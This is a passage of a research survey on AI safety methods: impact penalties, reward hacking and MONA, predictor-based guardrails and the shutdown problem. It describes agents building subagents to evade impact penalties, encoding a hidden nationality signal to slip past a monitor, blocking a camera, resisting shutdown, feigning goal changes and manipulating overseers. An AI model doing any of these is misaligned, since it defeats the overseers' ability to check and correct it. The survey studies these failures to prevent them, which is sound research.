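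Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, and after that the intact vase is part of the baseline. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to predict how the world would develop with and without the latest action if the agent did nothing more, and to compare the predictions.

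Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for measuring side effects in some tasks. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Three measures of deviation

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They describe each world by a list V of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is:

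R = largest value, over all lists V, of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

Because the formula compares probabilities, accidents that nobody could predict don't count. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings an election, its impact is still low. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of the facts. They concede that an extremely powerful AI might take control and then set every fact to the expected value, so the penalty has to stop it before it takes control.

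Taken literally, the formula is too lenient. Suppose the list has 100 facts, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. An AI that fixes 90 of them leaves 1,024 equally likely lists, so R is only about 0.001. Comparing the facts one at a time would give an R of 0.5 if the AI fixed even one. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example and say that other versions could work.

Krakovna and colleagues measure lost options. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps needed to get there, down to 0 if the agent can never reach it. Relative reachability is then:

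deviation = average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but each further vase adds less. If an agent can break vases but not mend them, each breakage halves the number of states it can still reach. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state, the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001.

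Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q is the total reward the agent could obtain by taking a given action now and then pursuing that function as well as possible.

penalty = λ × (sum of |Q after the action − Q after doing nothing|) ÷ (sum of Q after doing nothing)

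For example, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing now, and λ is 0.67. The penalty for breaking a vase that one of the goals depends on is 0.67 × 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.22. The penalty for finding a master key that raises all three values to 15 is about 0.33.

Penalising an agent for becoming more capable can discourage it from escaping shutdown. If people are about to switch it off, escaping would increase what it could achieve compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would not penalise escaping.

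### Tests in small worlds

Researchers first tested these ideas on grids a few squares wide. Turner and colleagues used five, in which the agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, put a vase it had rescued back on the conveyor belt, or stop a pallet from reaching someone.

| Version of the agent | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
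| Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Vase |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Off switch |
| Attainable utility, without looking ahead | Off switch |
| Attainable utility, full version | None |

The version that did not look ahead failed because it compared only the next step. In a simplified example with the discount rate from these experiments, that gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 250. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted increases in reachability as well as decreases.

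In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, both newer measures performed well with the stepwise baseline, but the researchers picked β separately for each world, using a score for the behaviour they wanted. The designer of a real system would not have that score.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. It is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but its score doesn't count the green cells it may destroy along the way. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal that nobody designed. The agent explored at random, and a network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which served as the goal. The table compares this agent with one trained the same way but without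 a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Damage to green cells |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

One arbitrary goal protected the cells to some extent in every task, which supports the idea that damage tends to hinder many goals at once. But the researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, and the penalty did not prevent damage during training. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state protected the cells better when nothing else in the world moved. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent trained with this cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

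### Setting the weight

As the penalty weight λ increased in SafeLife, the agent eventually stopped moving. A designer might therefore start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Suppose a modest plan has a task score of 0.5 and a measured impact of 10, and a drastic plan has a score of 1 and an impact of 15. With an impact penalty weight of 0.07, doing nothing is best. At 0.06, the drastic plan is worth 0.1 and the modest one −0.1. The drastic plan's lead grows as the weight falls, so the agent never chooses the modest one.

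Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a task score with a ceiling that is fairly easy to approach. If the modest plan scores 0.95 and the drastic plan has an impact of 1,000, any weight on impact between about 0.00005 and 0.095 makes the agent choose the modest plan. This works only if the measure assigns a high impact to the drastic plan.

### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models now cause ordinary side effects in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of the runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent still included an unauthorised change. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026)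 reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. It also describes POLAR, a guard outside the model that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to such agents. Several weaker models score each action the main agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious default action, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve under other goals.

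Their method also sets the weight automatically. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations as the target, and the weight rises after each violation and falls after each clean step. With a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.1, a violation adds 0.09 and a clean step subtracts 0.01, so the weight settles when there is one violation for every nine clean steps. If the default action is always safe and the overseers score every other action differently from it, the long-run rate cannot exceed the target.

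Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventures with moral choices, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. In one game, without a penalty, the player committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54. With a 10 per cent target, the rate was 10.9 per cent and the reward was 49. Always taking the safest action earned 35. In a separate coding test, a stronger agent sometimes had instructions to plant security flaws. Weaker overseers also kept it close to the chosen rate, but it solved far fewer problems.

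The method can learn from harm only after it has happened and someone has noticed it. It is therefore useful for frequent, minor violations, but Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Good and bad undoing

The stepwise baseline removes any incentive for an agent to undo its effects, even when undoing them would be good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, but no reward for closing it. If the penalty applied to all changes, the agent would even be penalised for closing the door, because by then the default outcome is a broken vase.

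Krakovna and colleagues therefore return to the inaction baseline and replace the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. On its own, this reward would encourage interference, since an agent could keep more future tasks possible by stopping someone from eating their lunch. So they give the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that it could also have done the task had it followed the baseline. They prove that, in a world without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere.

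The agent might still put the rescued vase back on the belt. One answer is to keep rewarding it for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, and that some tasks have no clear end. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the finished task, which the agent must leave alone, from its other effects, which it may undo. The agent would then have to leave the rescued vase intact, but could close the door it had opened to get to the shop. This requires an accurate causal model, and they leave tasks without a definite goal state as an open problem.

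### Building a second agent

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can evade it by giving power to something else. *Appendix*, an essay on how a subagent could get powerful, describes a robot in a long corridor that earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Changing its distance from the nearest teleporter would change its prospects of reaching the red button, so the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay always two moves away.

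If there are spare parts nearby, the robot can do better by building a second robot. The first robot's distance from the teleporter doesn't change while it builds, so it incurs no penalty. It then stands still for ever, which also incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot takes the teleporter and presses the blue button.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* traces this to a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting itself. For example, a robot that disables its ability to turn can walk straight past a forbidden button without a penalty, because it never becomes able to reach the button.

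Banning subagents would require defining them. *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* argues that any imperfect definition gives the agent a reason to build something that falls outside it. For example, the agent could roll a boulder towards the blue button, which would do the same job as a robot with a fixed program.

Changing the baseline helps more. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent defeats every measure under the stepwise baseline. Under the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to measures that do not refer to the agent's own abilities, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts. So the stepwise baseline, which prevents offsetting, is also the most exposed to subagents. These examples are constructed, and they assume an agent that can plan such an evasion. Building a subagent is no great obstacle for software,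 since an AI agent can often start another with a single command.

### Whether impact can be defined without values

Everything an AI does physically changes the future, if only by moving air around. A useful measure of side effects has to ignore most of these changes, and somebody has to decide which ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one process emits a kilogram of poison and another emits ten kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the AI will choose the poison. Changing the penalty's weight won't help, because that only affects whether the plant runs. The same penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

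The case for a neutral measure is that people's goals have a lot in common with arbitrary ones. Broken equipment, for example, hinders nearly any goal that requires it. In one of the grid experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, although none of them was about crates. But the measure protects only what the auxiliary goals depend on. An agent might delete the only photograph of someone's grandmother without losing any ability those goals require.

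Turner's (2022) thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes the role of values explicit. It recasts the problem as a game in which the AI learns its true objective only later, and until then does what is best on average across a range of plausible objectives. Someone has to supply those objectives, but listing plausible ones is easier than writing the correct one, because the list can contain many mistakes as long as it also covers what people care about. Overman and Bayati's test relies on values even more openly, since its overseers judge harm, honesty and fairness, and the default is the action with the fewest ethical violations.

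An impact measure can therefore reduce how much designers have to specify about human values, but it can't remove the need entirely. It works best where the things people care about are also useful for many other purposes.

### Large tasks

A cure for cancer would change the economy, the population and the future of medicine, and even the news that an AI had found one would have effects. If the penalty for side effects is strict enough to rule all of these out, the AI does nothing. A penalty lax enough to permit the cure also leaves room for other large effects.

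Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. The penalty could ignore the content of the AI's message, which would block other routes of influence but would not make the message itself safe. A more careful version exempts only a result that might have happened anyway. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and people later announce that the stock did better than all the others. A random pick would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand. The AI must keep the world similar to one where a random pick turned out to be the best stock. Like a quantilizer, the AI can't do much with a task that would almost never succeed by chance.

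Armstrong and Levinstein's boldest idea uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each would have a low impact if the other were switched off, because the laser would miss with only one of the two calculations. With both, it hits the asteroid. This works only while neither AI can observe that the other is running, which rules out robots that move around and see each other. It also illustrates a danger they acknowledge, that several AIs with a low impact individually could do great harm together. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and output, but they call this a patch and not a proof that no other gaps remain.

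## Limiting actions, time horizon and role instead of outcomes

Quantilizers and impact penalties restrain a system that is pursuing some outcome. A designer could instead avoid giving the system an open-ended outcome to pursue. The system could have motives about its own actions, be trained with rewards for one step at a time, or only answer questions and let people decide how to act on the answers.

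### Motives that apply to actions

Marklund and colleagues call objectives that judge actions directly "deontological", in contrast to consequentialist ones. For example, someone with a rule against lying considers only whether what they are about to say is a lie. They won't lie today even if they will predictably tell five lies tomorrow as a result, whereas someone trying to minimise the number of lies would tell one to prevent the five.

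In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith argues that an advanced AI should check whether each action open to it follows its instructions, and reject any that doesn't. The AI would then have no reason to resist shutdown so that it could obey more instructions later, because it wouldn't be trying to maximise how much it obeys.

Such an AI could still work towards distant results. If its owner told it to make money over ten years, it would plan ten years ahead, but only because the instruction requires it. Another copy with different instructions would plan for something else. The owner would also tell it not to break the law, and it would have to care about following that instruction too.

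Carlsmith wants to prevent what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He thinks even an AI with perfect long-term values would probably take control, since it could expect better results than quarrelling humans would achieve. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives, at least one of which will be open-ended and never fully satisfied. Carlsmith replies that one such drive is enough to make an AI take over only if the AI sees almost no downside to doing so. It may also dislike the means required, fear what would happen if it failed, or be fairly content with what it can get legitimately.

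### Why a filter tolerates more error than a target

Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong goal leads to a nearly worthless world if a system optimises it hard enough. But he thinks motives for rejecting actions can be less exact. He compares recognising cats in photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. A classifier with a somewhat odd concept of a cat will still get most new photographs right, but the image that scores highest on that concept may look nothing like a cat, because the search will find any place where the concept is wrong.

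He then imagines two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that gives the same answers in training. The second AI may still refuse to lie its way to power, just as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice. Someone who values honesty also usually makes sure their actions are honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

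Even an AI that did look for the most "schmonest" action would be less dangerous than one with a slightly wrong long-term goal. The action might be strange, but power mainly helps bring about later outcomes and does little to make the present action more honest.

This is a good reason to expect small errors to matter less, but the comparison with photographs has a weakness. Nobody searches through millions of photographs for one that will fool the classifier, whereas an AI trying to make money does search through possible plans, and the most profitable ones may be dishonest plans that it mistakes for honest ones.

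### The nearest permitted route

Carlsmith concedes this objection, which he calls the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying, perhaps by misleading people with true statements. Forbidding more actions doesn't solve the problem, and neither does a perfect understanding of human ethics if some route to power breaks no ethical rule.

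The danger depends heavily on how many routes there are. Suppose the AI's scruples rule out each route with an independent probability of 99 per cent (an invented figure). The chance that at least one route stays open is then about 10 per cent with 10 routes and over 99 per cent with 500. Carlsmith therefore also relies on restricting what the AI is able to do, and is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, for which such restrictions can still work.

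The scruples also need the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI will break them when enough is at stake, but if they are absolute, it may refuse any job with even a remote chance of breaking one. Carlsmith thinks the weight has to be finite.

Another objection is that an agent with such scruples is inconsistent over time, because at each moment it cares about not lying at that particular moment. Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AIs will avoid inconsistency because it lets others exploit them, for example by offering a series of trades that leaves them where they started but poorer. Carlsmith answers that the agent's preferences can be consistent at each moment, and that it may lose little by changing over time, since people who want to succeed usually gain more from energy and charm than from being immune to clever sequences of bets. He takes more seriously the simpler worry that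 an AI that can't break the law will make less money, so if it seeks profit it will always have a reason to get around the rule.

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. He hopes that earlier, weaker systems can help people find an alternative.

### Rewarding one step at a time

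Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages long plans, because a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval":

ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + overseer's approval now

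At each step the agent takes an action, and an overseer judges how much that action seems to help with the rest of the task. Training adjusts the agent using only the reward and the overseer's approval for that step, so later events don't change the score. The agent can therefore learn to make long plans only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two actions together to get an undeserved reward. For example, an agent might earn money by sending malicious software. If developers add a scanner that penalises malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no such reason to compress the code, because compression doesn't look useful to the overseer. The overseer doesn't need to have thought of this trick in advance.

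### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct test cases, even if they covered very little of the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial test cases and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

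In the second, a model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It praised the low ratio of debt to income of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had hardly any money left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

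The third was a simple grid game. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, an agent could get both boxes into the hole. The second point offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one box, which ended the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast and began to test approval signals that a model learns.

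In these tests, the mechanism prevented hacks that the researchers had deliberately set up. The two language-model tests had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

### What a short horizon gives up

The program AlphaGo won a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, missing such a move would make the agent a worse player. In the programming test, by contrast, the reward was faulty and the short horizon improved the code. How much performance developers lose by using MONA therefore depends on how far they can trust their measure of success. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking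 people could still mostly detect and fix.

The overseer's approval must not depend on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval the agent received depended on the result. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the right answer, and the hidden use of nationality returned. A similar problem could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning how the agent would get it.

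An overseer with poor foresight gives poor guidance. In the grid game, the researchers could compensate by letting the agent plan several steps ahead. Even when approval was very unreliable, some planning horizon was long enough for the agent to finish the task but too short for it to block the camera. But a designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't tell at what horizon it becomes possible.

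MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming model could still have written code that listed the expected answers. It could also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad action was good. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, which may be a severe restriction for a system that can do great harm in one step. A model may also have picked up motives elsewhere in its training that could lead it to plan hacks this method never rewarded.

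### Predicting without acting

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool, like Google Maps, rather than an agent. Google Maps works out which route scores best and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route itself. A closely related idea is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

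One danger is that an oracle might make its answers come true. If its training rewards accurate forecasts, it gains from making the world easier to predict. It might also steer its users towards easy questions.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the research organisation LawZero, has proposed a design called Scientist AI that is meant to avoid this (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

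In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor whose developers would first use software to rewrite most of the training text as records of who claimed what. "The reservoir is safe" becomes "on this date, the water company wrote that the reservoir is safe", which is true even if the water is poisonous. The predictor must also give a probability to the plain claim that the reservoir is safe, as one possible explanation of why the company wrote this. If the company would have written it whether or not the reservoir was safe, the record is weak evidence that it is. The aim is for the predictor to answer questions about what is true instead of imitating what people would say, a distinction that also causes difficulty in the pointers problem.

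Training uses a fixed dataset, and the results of the predictor's answers never feed back into it. Developers are also not allowed to choose between two saved versions based on which forecast better after release. Such results can go into the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

Some predictions still change what they predict, as when a forecast affects an election. The predictor can estimate the effect of publishing each possible forecast, but more than one may come true if published. Choosing which one to publish is then a choice about the future, which code outside the predictor has to make by rules that people can inspect.

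### Checking another agent's actions

A predictor that never acts could limit an agent's actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other code checks these estimates against fixed limits before allowing the installation.

Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, the system blocks an action if taking it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with doing nothing, by more than a threshold. The table applies this rule with invented probabilities, natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, which allows an action to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7.

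| Chance of harm without the patch | Chance of harm with the patch | Difference in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.10 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Block |
| One in a billion | One in 100 million | 2.30 | Block |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Allow |

The rule is strict about making a rare disaster more likely but lenient when harm is already common. The last patch adds far more harm than the two blocked ones, so a designer would probably also want to limit the absolute increase in probability.

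### What the safety proof assumes

A predictor could defeat this check by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make some specified harm too likely even with the check in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All the predictors that random initialisation could produce can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

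They think R is tiny because a serious plot would require many false reassurances that fit together. If it takes 40, and a random predictor has an independent one-in-two chance of giving each, only about one predictor in a trillion would give all 40. Even if training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a billion. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

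The proof requires both numbers to be small, which the paper argues for but doesn't prove. The example relies mostly on the mistakes being independent, but a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate one kind of harm, could cause all 40. If the data cover that kind of harm, the flaw also makes the predictor less accurate, so training should tend to remove it. If they don't, the predictor may be wrong because it lacks data, and the theorem doesn't cover mistakes of that kind.

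The paper sets out what the rewriting software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also leaves open whether the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, whether several predictors would be safe together, and how to resist people who craft questions to mislead the system.

### Tools that become agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't leave such systems as tools. Drivers, for example, want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. Human approval also slows decisions down. If it takes half the time of each decision, no improvement in the AI can more than double the speed. And people contribute less as the AI improves. In chess tournaments where humans and programs played as teams, humans at first strengthened the teams, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly determined the results.

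Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a hard question. It can also behave as a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a related objection, that a system can't distinguish causes from correlations without either acting or making assumptions about causes. One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects. The predictor's data would also include the results of other people's experiments. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes using predictions to design new experiments, which people could carry out. These points answer the claim that a predictor could never learn about causes, but an agent that ran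 its own experiments might still learn faster.

Bengio's plans partly confirm Gwern's prediction. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, he said that the next step after the guardrail is an agent built from the same predictor. It would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly. Bengio expects similar mathematics to give this agent similar guarantees, but the published theorem covers only the predictor.

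A tool's advice can also be dangerous if people follow it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* considers a plan chosen at random from those that would succeed at some enormously ambitious task, such as inventing fast-running computer emulations of whole human brains. It argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, whether a machine or a person did it, because most plans that succeed at something so hard involve gathering resources and removing threats. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may be its owner's most powerful resource, so the best plan may be to let the tool act.

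The argument about random plans doesn't apply directly to a predictor that can also estimate the harm a plan would do. The owner can ask for that estimate and reject the plan if the predicted harm is too great. But this works only if the predictor is right about plans unlike any in its data and the owner asks about the right harms.

### Where the optimisation remains

Each proposal moves the search for good outcomes somewhere else.

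| Proposal | In training | In search at run time | In the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based motives | Teaches the AI to reject forbidden actions | The AI still searches for the outcomes people request | They choose the instructions |
| MONA | Rewards one step at a time | No direct limit on planning | The overseer supplies the foresight |
| Scientist AI | Rewards accurate predictions from fixed data | Separate code compares possible answers or actions | They choose the questions and act on the answers |

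A search can still be strong when people run it instead of the AI. A company that uses a predictor to score a million business plans and carries out the highest-scoring one is optimising strongly for the predictor's score. It will tend to pick a plan that the predictor overrates, even if the predictor reports its actual estimates and has no goals of its own.

The same thing can happen when a predictor checks an agent. Suppose the check misses one harmful plan in 10,000, and the agent responds to each refusal by trying a different harmful plan. If the misses are independent, the agent has a nearly 10 per cent chance of getting a harmful plan through in 1,000 attempts. If the operator stops the agent after the third refusal, the chance is only about 0.03 per cent.

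## Keeping the ability to correct or stop the system

Designers choose a system's goal and limits before it runs, and some of those choices will be wrong. To fix these mistakes, people need to be able to change the goal or switch the system off. With today's simpler programs this takes no special design. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information about being shut down and no way to prevent it, so people alone decide whether it stops. If a system has information about its off switch and can interfere with it, whether it stops also depends on the system's goal.

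### Why a goal is a reason to stay on

A robot that wants a pink car would have a reason to resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't get the car once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has a similar reason to resist a change of goal. If its owner wants to reprogram it to prefer blue, the robot judges that plan by its present goal, which a blue car fails to meet. It might even pretend to prefer blue until the owner can no longer change it.

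*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or report the damage. It must also stay correctable as it changes itself and builds new systems.

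They think that penalising each kind of resistance, though an obvious remedy, is a poor one. If a robot still gains from misleading its owner, it will look for a way to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want a system that has no incentive to resist.

To make the problem manageable, they study a single button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent's utility function should meet five requirements:

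1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### Paying a system to shut down

A designer could try to meet these requirements by rewarding the agent for shutting down. Suppose a robot expects to score 10 if it keeps running, and its owner has a 20 per cent chance of pressing the shutdown button. The robot can give up 1 point to either jam the button or make sure that the owner presses it. The table gives its expected score for each choice.

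| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam it | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 19 |

The robot leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 5 and 11.25. If it then finds an opportunity that raises its normal score to 100, the acceptable range becomes 95 to 101.25, and a robot with a reward of 10 will jam the button.

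Rewarding shutdown too much can be as dangerous as rewarding it too little. If the robot can't reach the shutdown button, it may do something harmful so that people will press it. If it can reach the button, it is fairly safe but of little use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that shuts itself down as soon as it can, because its rewards are zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else.

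Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, recommend giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. The AI would do useful work as a means to that end. If it became able to escape human control, it would use that ability to reach its off switch and shut itself down, so the shutdown would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. They argue that the danger of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. That seems right where pressing the button is easier than threatening anyone. But to get any work out of the AI, people have to keep the button out of its reach until the work is done, which gives it a reason to pressure them in the meantime.

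### Utility indifference

The designer can use a reward that adjusts to the agent's prospects instead of a fixed one. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI watched by a guard whose finger is on a detonator. An ordinary AI that wanted to misbehave would first try to take control of the explosives or the guard, but an AI indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to.

Soares and colleagues analyse a version of this idea. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down properly. The agent first takes an action a, then sees whether anyone presses the button, then acts again. Its utility is:

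if nobody presses the button: U_N

if someone presses it: U_S + f(a)

f(a) = expected U_N if nobody presses, given a − expected U_S if someone presses, given a

The first part of f compensates the agent for what it would have achieved by continuing. The second part cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. An action therefore has the same expected utility whether or not the button is pressed, and this remains true however the agent's prospects change.

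This meets the first requirement, because f depends only on the earlier action. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can't change f, so it maximises U_S by shutting down. The agent also won't give up anything, however small, just to change the probability that someone presses the button.

### Why an indifferent agent lets its switch decay

An agent that won't give up any of its score to prevent shutdown also won't give up any to keep shutdown possible. Suppose the painting robot is writing software for an automatic sprayer. It can make the sprayer stop whenever the robot is shut down, but doing so takes a little time and lowers the robot's normal score by 1 point. If the sprayer ignores the button, it will keep spraying after shutdown, which scores −1,000 under U_S.

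| | Sprayer stops too | Sprayer ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The robot builds the sprayer that ignores the button, because the compensation makes up for the whole loss of 1,000, as it would for a loss of a million. Soares and colleagues prove this in general, so the scheme fails the fourth requirement. They consider the flaw hard to fix because it comes from the balancing itself.

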